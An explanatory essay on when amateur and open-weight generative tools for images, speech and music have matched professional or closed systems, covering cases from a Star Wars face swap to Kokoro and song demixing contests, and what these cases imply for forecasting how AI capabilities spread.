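# When amateur open tools match professional work, and what that implies for forecasts of how AI capabilities spread

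## What does it mean for an amateur tool to beat a professional one?

Software that uses machine learning to make or alter images, speech and text came first, for the most part, from research laboratories and large companies. Hobbyists and small volunteer projects now use it, modify it and occasionally produce results that audiences rate as highly as professional work, or higher. Researchers call the spread of a capability, or of the means to produce it, from its first holder to others *diffusion*. (The image generators known as "diffusion models" share only the word.)

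The second season of the television series *The Mandalorian*, set in the Star Wars universe, ended in December 2020 with the return of Luke Skywalker, whom Lucasfilm's effects division, Industrial Light and Magic, had made to look young again. Many fans disliked the face. A YouTuber known as Shamook spent four days reworking the footage with deepfake software, which uses machine learning to fabricate or replace faces. The Independent reported that Industrial Light and Magic then hired him. His video had more than two million views, according to TVBEurope.

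It is hard to say in what sense Shamook's version beat the studio's. The evidence that his was better consists of fans' opinions, a view count and a job, and the people who judged it knew which version was his. He also started with the studio's finished shot, so he only had to improve the face. For questions about diffusion, an amateur is an individual or volunteer group working without a professional budget, whatever their skill. Shamook is a borderline case because his channel earned money from sponsors and paying subscribers, according to The Tilt.

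Forecasters care about such cases because the same thing might happen with dangerous capabilities, which could help someone cause serious harm, such as by attacking computer networks or making a pathogen. A developer can watch, limit or withdraw the use of such a capability while only it and its approved users have access, but nobody can do so once anyone can download it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for these capabilities, treats the delay before a capability becomes openly available as preparation time for defenders. If one person with four spare days can improve on a film studio's work, that delay might be very short. Whether this inference holds depends on who caught up and in what respect.

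### Closed models, open-weight models and lag

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model learned in training and determine how it responds to any input. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file private and lets people use the model only through its own service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight* model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that such a release has "no undo button" because copies keep circulating, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training.

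People often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data, and often part of the code. Outsiders can therefore adapt these models but can't reproduce them. Access to the weights matters most for who can misuse a model.

Few people who adapt models train one from scratch. They start with a *base model*, a large model that someone else has already spent heavily to train, and continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This is called *fine-tuning*. Its cheapest popular form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small add-on and leaves the base model unchanged.

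The *frontier* is the best performance that any model has reached at a given date. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measures an open-weight model's *lag* as how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a composite index of difficult tests in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model had scored 60 by June, so a lag of 3.4 months does not mean that GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier.

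### Three kinds of actor

The label "open source" also covers people with very different resources. Some are lone hobbyists like Shamook. Others are volunteer or small academic groups, such as EleutherAI, an independent collective that set out to rebuild GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Still others are funded companies that release their models' weights. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, lists the leading organisations as Meta, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, none of which is an amateur. When GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4, one company has caught up with another, but hobbyists are no more able to train such a model themselves.

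The years after GPT-3 show most clearly how much that distinction matters. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities in 2022, traced who had built comparable models. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, the only publicly known models of its class had come from machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from partnerships that included one. EleutherAI had tried to match GPT-3 and had not succeeded. Yet Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people could by then run such a model on their own equipment, because some of the organisations that built one had shared the weights.

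Download counts are good evidence that individuals have become important distributors and adapters of AI models, but they provide very little evidence about whether individuals can produce a base model. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Companies accounted for about 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while individual users rose from about 17% to 39% and volunteer communities from nothing to nearly 10%. But a download credited to an individual may be a company's base model with a new artistic style added, or the same model compressed to fit a smaller computer. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who do this work, three of which drew over 22% of the past year's downloads. In some of their analyses they credit such downloads to the developer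 of the base model instead, and they regard both ways of counting as valid.

### Four meanings of "outperform"

A claim that an amateur tool beat a professional one can rest on any of at least four different comparisons, and a tool that wins on one can lose on the others.

For pictures, voices and music, the most convincing comparison is a *blind preference test*, in which people choose between two outputs without knowing which system made them. Hiding the source matters because fans already annoyed with a studio, for example, may well favour the outsider. A fair test of the Skywalker scene would have shown both versions, unlabelled and in random order, to people who had not followed the argument. Even then, the result would apply only to the clips shown. If somebody picks the best samples, a tool that produces one superb clip in fifty attempts can beat one that produces a decent clip every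 time.

Claims about language models usually rest on *benchmarks*, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Benchmarks allow exact comparison, but the result depends on which ones are used. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. This is probably because public questions, or close variants of them, end up in training data and raise scores more than they raise ability. A small project that announces a record on a public benchmark may therefore be further behind than it appears.

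An amateur tool can also beat a professional one by being *as good at a far lower cost*. Users benefit from this, but later developers get much of the saving without effort because prices are falling across the field. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year, so a team that matches last year's leading model at a fifth of the price has roughly kept up with the trend. Training costs have fallen too. Cottier estimated the computing cost of the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate imitation two years later, which used chips up to six times as efficient. AISI compared the costs of two current models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per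 task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A lower price matters for forecasts of spread even when the best available performance has not improved, because more people can afford to try.

Last, a tool may be *better at one narrow task*. Shamook had one face to fix in one scene and could give all his time to it, while the studio had a whole episode to finish. Results on narrow tasks carry over poorly to longer work. On short tests of single hacking skills, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models released four months before it. On a simulated break-in to a company network, which takes 32 linked steps, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, but forecasters should still worry about getting this gap wrong, because someone who wants to do harm generally has to complete the whole chain.

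### Four routes by which a capability spreads

Cottier's case studies also supply a scheme for how a capability gets from one holder to the next. Bread will do as an illustration.

In *open publication*, a developer releases its work, including the method. In *replication*, a rival who lacks the method studies the product and what has been written about it, then keeps trying until its own version is hard to tell from the original. Cottier's strict standard for replicating an AI model requires training a model of identical design from scratch and coming within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In *incremental research*, a group changes a known method, without trying to copy anyone, and gets a result as good as the leading one. In *multiple discovery*, two groups independently reach the same result, probably because they learned from the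 same sources.

GPT-3 spread by several of these routes in turn. OpenAI described the model in May 2020 but did not release its weights. By that December, DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had used incremental research to build Gopher, a better model whose weights it also withheld. Cottier counted nine models of GPT-3's class built this way, none with widely available weights. In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by his count, Meta finished its replication and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Open publication became the main route almost at once, since far more people could download such a model than could build one. Multiple discovery played little part. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, another group would have needed about six more months to find the same thing, with a range of one to 18 months. He left out theft and leaks,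 which had not mattered in his cases.

Who can match a professional tool depends largely on whether they must train a model themselves or can use a published one. Replicating GPT-3 took millions of dollars and a team with years of joint experience in training large models. Cottier estimated that one very strong computer-science graduate, after three months of preparation, could use BLOOM, an openly published model of about the same size, to generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of computing. An amateur who seems to have matched a laboratory has often used a model that a company paid to train.

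### The two quantities a forecast needs

A capability becomes widely available at *T* + *L*, where *T* is the date a closed frontier model first reaches the relevant level and *L* is the time others take to follow. Forecasting that date requires estimating both *T* and *L*.

The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why the second quantity deserves as much attention as the first. The cost of building the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is one such level, so after the frontier passes it, high costs protect the public only for a while. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", which should be used to strengthen defences. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer, just as slower spread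 does, because defenders can start earlier.

Both quantities are hard to determine. Laboratories do not always announce a capability when they have it. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine. Measuring from publication therefore sets *T* too late and makes the lag look shorter than it was.

The lag also differs from one follower to another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in 2026. Its 2025 estimate for models that fit on a home computer's graphics card was up to a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this difference in a formal model of whether to release weights, in which skilled attackers and scattered defenders who cannot get a withheld model find adequate substitutes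 at different times. If the attackers find one sooner, withholding the model can delay the defenders more than the people it was meant to stop. Withholding may still be the better choice if it holds back enough of the less capable attackers.

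## When did hobbyists match studios and laboratories at making images?

Most of the evidence on images comes from a face swap in December 2020, a method volunteers developed in 2021 for turning captions into pictures, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022. In each case amateurs added to work that professionals had already paid for. The cases differ considerably in how much the amateurs added and how well anyone tested the results.

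### A face swap, December 2020

Lucasfilm filmed a body double for the Skywalker scene. Its visual-effects artists then used computer graphics to give the double the face of Mark Hamill, the original actor, who also supplied the voice, according to ScreenCrush's *A Star Wars Fan Went Viral Improving a 'Mandalorian' Scene*. Shamook posted his version on 21 December 2020.

Most deepfake software of the time used an encoder and two decoders, which were neural networks trained together. The encoder learned to compress pictures of two people into a short numerical description of pose, expression and lighting. Each decoder learned to redraw one person's face from that description. To make a swap, the user ran a frame of person A through the encoder and then through B's decoder, which drew B's face with A's expression. In the Skywalker scene, the studio had already provided the pose, expression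 and lighting.

The software was free, so hobbyists mainly needed hardware, pictures and time. Chris Ume, a visual-effects artist whose fake videos of Tom Cruise spread on TikTok in early 2021, told Fortune (2021) that he used DeepFaceLab, an open-source program, on powerful graphics hardware. He trained it on 13,000 images of Cruise and then on another 5,000 to 6,000. The training took about two months, and each short clip then took two or three days. Shamook probably worked in a similar way. If so, the four days reported in Giant Freakin Robot's *Deepfake YouTuber Hired By Lucasfilm After Viral Luke Skywalker Video* may cover only the last stage, without the training or a lot of practice on earlier videos.

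Without a blind test, the case for Shamook's version rests on opinion, some of it from professional design writers. Creative Bloq's *The Star Wars deepfake so incredible the creator got hired by Lucasfilm* compared the studio's Luke to a video-game character, with lifeless eyes and overly smooth skin, and judged Shamook's far more realistic. The job offer is better evidence than the view count, because Industrial Light and Magic is qualified to judge effects work. But studios hire on a body of work, and Shamook had made other well-known face swaps, including one of Han Solo. The hire is therefore stronger evidence of his skill than of the quality of this one clip.

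In its statement on the hire, reprinted by Giant Freakin Robot, Lucasfilm said that Industrial Light and Magic had been investing in machine learning for several years. The studio therefore had some access to the technology but used another method for this shot. Shamook showed that it had probably picked the worse method for this face, but he did not show that a hobbyist had a capability the studio lacked. His own output slowed after he joined, and he told his followers, in a message quoted by Pocket-lint, that he had not had time for new videos.

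### Pictures from captions, 2021

On 5 January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model that drew pictures from written descriptions. It published a few results but did not release the model. On the same day it released CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption but can't draw. Vice reported a few months later that hobbyists had found an indirect way to get DALL-E's abilities by using CLIP. *Alien Dreams*, an account of the scene that the Berkeley student Charlie Snell wrote for ML Berkeley, dates the first attempts to the day after the release.

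CLIP consists of two networks. One converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other converts a piece of text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and a caption that belong together produce similar lists. Separately, academic and company researchers had published image generators that drew convincing pictures but could not follow a caption. One of these, VQGAN, came from Heidelberg University in December 2020, and draws its picture from a grid of numbers. Hobbyists joined the two like this:

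1. Fill VQGAN's grid with random values and let it draw a picture, which at this stage is noise.
2. Make many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping, tilting and recolouring it at random and adding speckle.
3. Have CLIP convert the copies and the caption into lists of numbers, and measure how far apart they are.
4. Calculate, for every number in the grid, which small change would bring the picture closer to the caption, and make all those changes at once.
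5. Draw the picture again from the new grid and repeat, 400 times in the published experiments.

Neither model changes during this process. Only the grid does, so there is nothing to train. The copies are necessary because CLIP's guidance from a single picture is erratic, and averaging over many versions steadies it. The full quantity that the procedure reduces is

loss = *D* + *α* · (1/*N*) Σ *z*²

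where *D* is the average distance between the copies and the caption, *z* stands for each of the *N* numbers in the grid, and *α* sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises large values, which clears away stray patches of texture. To edit an existing photograph, the user starts from the photograph instead of noise and leaves everything else alone.

Ryan Murdock, an artist and engineer, published the first popular version, The Big Sleep, within a few weeks of CLIP's release, using an older generator. He connected CLIP to VQGAN on 4 March, according to Vice. Katherine Crowson, a computer scientist working with EleutherAI, did much the same at about the same time and released her version in April. Oppenlaender (2022), in *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation*, writes that The Big Sleep inspired Crowson, while Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe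 the two efforts as simultaneous and add that Murdock had not released his version and declined to be a co-author. Either way, it resembles multiple discovery, since two people combined CLIP and VQGAN within weeks of each other once both were public.

Less than eight hours after OpenAI published the component of DALL-E that converts the model's internal codes into pixels, Murdock was posting pictures made by combining it with CLIP. Most users could take part without owning special equipment, because the code ran in Colab, Google's free service for running programs in a web browser. Oppenlaender counts Colab among the main causes of the scene's growth. Users also found ways to improve the pictures without programming. A member of EleutherAI's chat server discovered that adding "rendered in unreal engine", the name of a video-game engine, to a caption made the pictures look much more realistic,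 presumably because CLIP had learned from captioned images of video games.

In a chapter of Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar's *Evo 2021 Late-Breaking Abstracts* (2021), Amy Smith, who trained in fine art, and Simon Colton describe trying four CLIP-guided image generators. Of the 48 images they made on the theme "holographic", three were unusable and 39 clearly related to the caption. Smith picked four for a possible exhibition. This is a useful report from a working artist, but she was judging images she had made herself and had no professional system to compare them with.

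Crowson and colleagues came closest to a proper comparison. They recruited people to rate how well pictures matched 12 captions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Parameters | New training, in hours on one V100 chip | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 227 million | 0 | 4.6 |
| GLIDE, small public version | 941 million with CLIP guidance, 783 million without | 19,200 | 3.3 with CLIP guidance, 2.3 without |
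| minDALL-E | 1.3 billion | 792 | 2.7 |

VQGAN-CLIP, the volunteers' method, had the highest rating on 11 of the 12 captions, even though raters saw the best of five pictures from each rival and only the first picture from VQGAN-CLIP.

These results still don't show that hobbyists had matched OpenAI. Crowson and colleagues asked to study DALL-E and its successor, GLIDE, but OpenAI's researchers refused. Crowson's team instead used two public models: a cut-down GLIDE that OpenAI had released, and minDALL-E, an outside group's imitation about a tenth the size of the original. By their figures, the full DALL-E had 12 billion parameters and the full GLIDE 5 billion. Their conclusion that their method outperforms "prior approaches like DALL-E and GLIDE" therefore goes further than their evidence. But they fairly complain that nobody outside OpenAI could check its results, and they call the readiness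 to accept those results a symptom of unequal power in the field.

The choice of captions and the instructions to raters also matter. Crowson and colleagues picked the captions themselves, drawing on their experience with these models, although they did not know how any model would handle a particular caption. They told raters to put fit to the caption above picture quality, so a crude drawing of the right thing should beat a beautiful drawing of the wrong thing. That standard is reasonable, but the method adjusts each picture 400 times to improve that same fit. They said they were not aiming for pictures that could pass as real photographs. They did not state how many people did the rating.

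Snell, who admired these pictures, thought them less precise and of lower quality than what OpenAI had shown from DALL-E. He told Vice they were the first good ones "publicly available", which is probably the best short description of the achievement. In May 2022 Google reported a direct comparison in which people preferred pictures from Imagen, a generator it had not released, to those from VQGAN-CLIP and several other systems, for both quality and fit to the caption. Google was testing its own product, so its result deserves some of the same caution, but it agrees with Snell's impression.

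The volunteers' cost advantage was real but smaller than the zero in the table suggests, because that figure leaves out the training of CLIP and VQGAN, which OpenAI and Heidelberg had already done. The method was also slow. On a V100, a data-centre chip, it took about 188 seconds per picture, against 16 for minDALL-E and 10 for GLIDE. On the older K80, which Crowson and colleagues describe as the best chip easily available on a free Colab account, it took more than 15 minutes, although elsewhere they put the time in a Colab notebook at under three. They estimate that training minDALL-E breaks even after about 15,800 pictures and training GLIDE after about 384,000, so a hobbyist making a few hundred pictures is far better off without training. Training makes more sense for a company with millions of users, yet more than a dozen commercial apps adopted the volunteers' method, and people used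 it over 10 million times on those services. The project also had some backing from CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company that made many of the experiments possible and provided computing for a free public demonstration.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022

By 2022 newer kinds of image generator were replacing the CLIP method. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and admitted users from a waiting list. Four and a half months later, on 22 August, Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generated an image in seconds and could run on a good home graphics card.

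Stable Diffusion was not an amateur model, although people often describe it as a case of hobbyists overtaking a laboratory. Academics, several of whom had earlier built VQGAN, designed it with staff at Runway, a company that makes video software. Stability AI supplied the computing. According to the model's documentation, training took 150,000 hours on A100 chips, roughly sixteen times the computing used for the public version of GLIDE. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, estimated the cost at about $600,000. That is much less than it cost to train GPT-3, but it would have been hard for a group of friends to raise. Two months after the release, Stability AI announced that it had raised $101 million from investors.

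Stable Diffusion learned from parts of an index of 5.85 billion captioned web images compiled by LAION, a non-profit based in Germany that volunteers started. LAION used CLIP, OpenAI's one open release in January 2021, to remove images whose captions didn't match, and the first versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text network to interpret the user's request. CLIP thus helped to produce the main free competitor to OpenAI's closed product nineteen months later.

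Volunteers contributed more after the release. A developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 wrote the browser interface through which many people used the model. Crowson published faster ways of running it that needed fewer steps per picture. Others cut the memory it required. Thousands fine-tuned their own versions, often with LoRA, to draw in a particular style or, in many cases, to depict real people without their consent. Academic researchers also contributed tools such as ControlNet, which came from Stanford University in early 2023 and lets a user fix a figure's pose or a building's outline.

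*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, a 2023 study by another group at Stanford, is probably the best test of whether small teams matched DALL-E 2. People rated pictures from 26 generators, and DALL-E 2 came first for fit to the caption. Close behind were versions of Stable Diffusion that small outside teams had fine-tuned on attractive, realistic pictures, and raters found the pictures from fine-tuned versions of this kind the most appealing of all. Small teams had therefore roughly matched a leading laboratory's product, and surpassed it on visual appeal. However, they did so by fine-tuning a model that somebody else had paid to train, and DALL-E 2 was by then a year old.

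Stable Diffusion's release may also have influenced OpenAI, which dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 five weeks later, in late September 2022. But OpenAI had already been admitting many more people since July and might have dropped the list anyway.

### Blind rankings in late 2026

Two organisations now provide better evidence by running large blind preference tests continuously. On Arena (2026), visitors type a request, see results from two unnamed models and vote. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, runs a similar contest. Both convert the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model that leads another by *d* points should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their direct contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

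Arena's art ranking on 29 November 2026 covers 88 image generators. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst leads with 1,422 points, and all of the top 15 are closed. The best open-weight model is Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, which Arena puts at 86% of the leader's score, or about 1,220 points. At that gap, voters should prefer it to the leader in about one of every four direct comparisons. It trails the leader but wins often enough to be useful to almost anybody.

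Arena's general ranking in January 2026 had shown a smaller gap. The highest open-weight model, from the Chinese company Tencent, was eighth with 1,150 points, 88 behind the leader, and would be expected to win nearly 40% of direct contests. The general ranking covers all requests and the other list covers only art, so the figures can't establish that the gap has widened. The top positions change fast. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced second place in the general ranking on 10 August, and by late November six models ranked above MAI-Image-2.6 on the art list.

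Chinese companies make the leading open-weight image models, and the lead changes within weeks. On 12 November, MiniMax's H3-Image led Artificial Analysis's open-weight rankings for both making and editing pictures, according to *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. By 28 November, Ant Group's Ming-Image-0.2-Design led the ranking for making pictures, according to Faisal's *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (2026). That model has 6 billion parameters and specialises in posters, product pictures and web layouts. News that a model tops an open-weight list is easy to misread, since H3-Image was 25th on Arena's art list at the end of November.

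Companies' own comparisons need the same care. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Alibaba's internal tests put its model ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.0. On Arena's art list, the slightly newer Nano Banana 2.1 is 13th, above every open-weight model. The size of Alibaba's model matters more for how AI capabilities spread. Martindale reports that it has 7 billion parameters and makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers in 2020. The model's images are some way behind the best, but anyone with that six-year-old card can now make them.

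These rankings test general-purpose generators on whatever visitors request, and the open-weight models near the top all come from companies. A hobbyist who has fine-tuned one of those open-weight models to draw a single character may well beat GPT-Image at drawing that character, just as Shamook beat the studio at one face, but the rankings would not include that result. On general requests, models fall behind quickly. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from late 2024, ranks 83rd of the 88 models, one place below OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

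Open and closed models look closer in video. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a November ranking, based on Artificial Analysis's blind votes, that places at least one open-weight model in the top three for quality. According to the same article, the field was largely closed a year earlier.

The evidence from Arena's video list is less clear. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena rankings from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three in the first week of September. By mid-November it ranked eighth, behind two versions of ByteDance's Seedance. Alibaba published the weights of some earlier versions of Wan but kept others to its own service, so Wan 3.0's rank is evidence about open models only if Alibaba published its weights too. Training the leading video generators of recent years also cost far more than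 the $600,000 that Mostaque gave for Stable Diffusion, so it is very unlikely that volunteers trained any of the contenders on either list.

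## When did they do so with speech, singing and recorded music?

Amateurs have built more of their own tools for sound than for pictures. Good speech and music models can be very small, so an individual can sometimes train one from scratch. The main cases are a website for cartoon voices (2020), a tiny speech model (2024), a long effort to split finished songs into their parts, and the software that people used in 2023 to sing in the voices of famous artists. The evidence is strongest for song splitting, because volunteers and companies entered the same contests.

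### 15.ai, 2020

15.ai, a free website that opened in March 2020, turned typed text into speech in the voices of fictional characters, including the cast of *My Little Pony*. Its developer, known only as 15, had begun the work as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and paid for the site with earnings from a start-up.

Neural speech systems of the time needed a lot of recorded speech. Google's Tacotron 2, from 2018, usually learned from tens of hours, and it failed to produce intelligible speech when researchers gave it only 24 minutes. In *Voice Cloning for the Masses*, the newsletter The Batch reported that the site's developer, 15, said he or she had a technique for learning a new voice from less than 15 minutes of recordings. It was inspired by a 2019 paper on transfer learning, in which a model first learns speech in general from many people and then needs only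 a little from a new speaker. 15 declined to explain the rest. The site's name refers to a bolder claim, that 15 seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. Outsiders couldn't check either figure because 15 released neither the method nor the weights.

The recordings were also unusually good. Volunteers on the message board 4chan had trimmed, cleaned and transcribed thousands of lines from *My Little Pony* and labelled each by emotion, and 15 trained on their collection.

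Alex Irpan, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, later said that 15.ai was "arguably the highest quality voice generation model in the world" at its launch, ahead of Google's own. In January 2022 a company called Voiceverse advertised its voice technology with clips that it had secretly made on 15.ai. When 15 exposed this, the company said that its marketing team had found no better voice. Like the job offer to Shamook, this suggests that a professional rated the amateur's work highly, although Voiceverse was not a leading laboratory. Reviewers disagreed about the quality. Some admired the voice of GLaDOS, a robot from the game *Portal* who is supposed to sound artificial, while others complained of mispronounced words and odd intonation. The voice actor John Patrick Lowrie, whose own character was on the site, thought that the technology still had a long way to go. No one seems to have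 run a blind preference test.

15.ai was also a closed model, though one person, known as 15, ran it. Its servers cost up to $12,000 a month. 15 took it offline in September 2022 because of legal questions about copyright, and its users immediately lost the capability. A successor site ran from May 2025 until May 2026.

### Kokoro, 2024

A pseudonymous developer, hexgrad, released Kokoro, an open-weight, English-first speech model with 82 million parameters, on 25 December 2024. hexgrad (2025) reports that training the first public version, v0.19, took 500 hours on an A100 chip and cost $400. A second version a month later, with more voices and languages, took another 500 hours and brought the total to about $1,000.

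That figure leaves out several things that hexgrad got from others. The design, StyleTTS 2, came from academics who had published it. Sponsors contributed computing power. The training set for v0.19 held less than 100 hours of audio, some of it synthetic speech that other people had helped collect from large providers' closed systems. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as *distillation*, passes on some of the stronger model's quality without the cost of producing it. In a reply under a November 2024 post by hexgrad (2024), someone who is evidently the developer wrote that a detector built by ElevenLabs, a leading seller of synthetic voices, identified some of Kokoro's voices as ElevenLabs' own with 98% confidence. So Kokoro's training data probably included speech from ElevenLabs, whose product it was approaching in quality.

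Kokoro is known mainly for its ranking in TTS Spaces Arena, a blind preference test that a volunteer ran on Hugging Face. In *Add Kokoro, the #1 TTS Model in TTS-Spaces-Arena with only 82M params*, hexgrad listed the systems it had overtaken: Microsoft Edge's voices, then XTTS v2 (467 million parameters), MetaVoice (1 billion) and Parler Mini (880 million). Kokoro, with 82 million parameters, was far smaller than the three rivals whose size was public.

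But the contest drew its entrants mainly from free demonstrations on Hugging Face, and left out ElevenLabs and Play.HT, which sold some of the strongest commercial voices. It was also small. Kokoro had only 300 votes when hexgrad first announced that it was in the top three, which left its overall win rate uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

*TTS Arena (Legacy)* (mrfakename, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test that includes the commercial systems, so it gives a fairer picture. In its final table, ElevenLabs leads with 1,325 points, followed by four more closed systems. Kokoro v0.19 is sixth with 1,243, one point behind Play.HT, and is the highest-ranked open-weight model among the 25 entrants. That is a remarkable result for $400 of computing. Kokoro would be expected to win about 38% of its contests against ElevenLabs.

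### What an Elo score means

These tables use the same chess-style ratings as the image rankings, called Elo scores after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the gap between two systems again gives the probability *E* that system A will beat system B. After each vote, A's score changes by

*K* · (*S* − *E*)

where *S* is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *K* sets the size of the step. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A win that everybody expected therefore earns very little, and an upset earns a lot.

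In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* scored Kokoro v1.0 at 1,055 and the leader, Speechify's Simba 3.2, at 1,229. The 174-point gap implies that Kokoro wins about 27% of votes between the two.

Both scores have to come from the same table. In another mid-2026 edition, with a different leader on 1,224, Artificial Analysis had Kokoro at 1,066, although the model had not changed. Scores are relative to the other entrants and move when the field does. (The larger table holds one old model, Zonos, at exactly 1,000, apparently to keep the scale in place.)

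By mid-2026 Kokoro was 48th of 92 systems, and the top 19 were all closed. Four open-weight models, all from companies, ranked ahead of Kokoro, which shows that a lead among free models can be short. The best of the four, Fish Audio S2 Pro, was 20th with 1,123 points.

The same table shows that Kokoro had only partly caught up with closed systems when hexgrad released v1.0 in January 2025. OpenAI's TTS-1 HD, from November 2023, and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, from August 2023, both score over 40 points higher, so listeners still slightly prefer closed voices that were more than a year old when Kokoro v1.0 appeared. Kokoro is about level with Google's Chirp 3 HD and Amazon's Polly Generative, and at 65 cents per million characters it is the cheapest system listed, against $10 for Simba 3.2. It also beats the academics' original StyleTTS 2 by 171 points, so hexgrad's choice of training data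 greatly improved a design that anyone could have used.

Voters in this contest hear the same sentence from two systems and pick the one that sounds more natural. They do not test how well a system can clone a particular person's voice, an ability that fraudsters now exploit and that Kokoro was not built to have. The test may also miss weaknesses in emotional speech. According to the reply quoted above, apparently from hexgrad, Kokoro was trained on almost no emotional audio, and its standard voices were averages, which tend to sound neutral.

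### Splitting a song into its parts

Producers often want a singer's voice without the band, or the band without the singer, from a recording that has already mixed them. Software for this task, *demixing*, usually estimates four parts: vocals, drums, bass and everything else. Researchers score each estimate by its signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in decibels:

SDR = 10 · log₁₀ ( Σ *s*² / Σ (*s* − *ŝ*)² )

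Here *s* is the true recording of the part, *ŝ* is the software's estimate, and the sums run over the whole song. The lower sum is the energy of the error, so each increase of 3 decibels halves it.

Sony ran a public contest in 2021 and commissioned 30 new songs for it, which no entrant could hear in advance. *Music Demixing Challenge 2021* (Mitsufuji, Fabbro and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,541 submissions from 61 teams. In the ranking that allowed any training data, the start-up AudioShake won with an average of 8.33 decibels, ahead of Alexandre Défossez of Facebook with 8.11 and a group from Korea University with 7.37. In a separate ranking, where all teams trained on the same public songs, an independent researcher came fourth with a blend of three models. Professionals had won, but winners had to publish their code to collect prize money.

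Volunteers behind Ultimate Vocal Remover, a free program, used the Korea University group's published code to train models on a larger collection of music. For a long time, these were the best models available for separating vocals, according to *Algorithms*, a page of scores on the demixing website MVSEP.

Sony and its partners used the same secret songs for a second contest in 2023, so the scores are directly comparable. Fabbro, Uhlich and colleagues (2024), in *The Sound Demixing Challenge 2023*, give these results for the ranking with no limits on training data:

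| Team | Who they were | Average SDR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| SAMI-ByteDance | The company that owns TikTok | 9.97 |
| ZFTurbo | Two researchers at a Russian microelectronics institute and an independent researcher | 9.26 |
| kimberley_jensen | An individual whose models Ultimate Vocal Remover distributed | 9.18 |
| kuielab | Korea University | 8.97 |

ByteDance scored highest but won no prize, because prizes still required disclosure. ZFTurbo took first prize. Jensen's and ZFTurbo's entries both scored well above the 8.33 that AudioShake had won with two years earlier. But AudioShake was not among the top five in 2023, so this doesn't show that they had passed its 2023 product.

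The ZFTurbo team argued that a competitive entry did not need any new training. They ran two vocal models from Ultimate Vocal Remover and one from Meta on a song and took a weighted sum of the outputs. They subtracted the resulting voice from the song to get the backing track. Then they ran four versions of Meta's model on the backing track and blended those outputs too, with different weights for each instrument. To choose the weights, they built an open benchmark, which the MVSEP site hosts.

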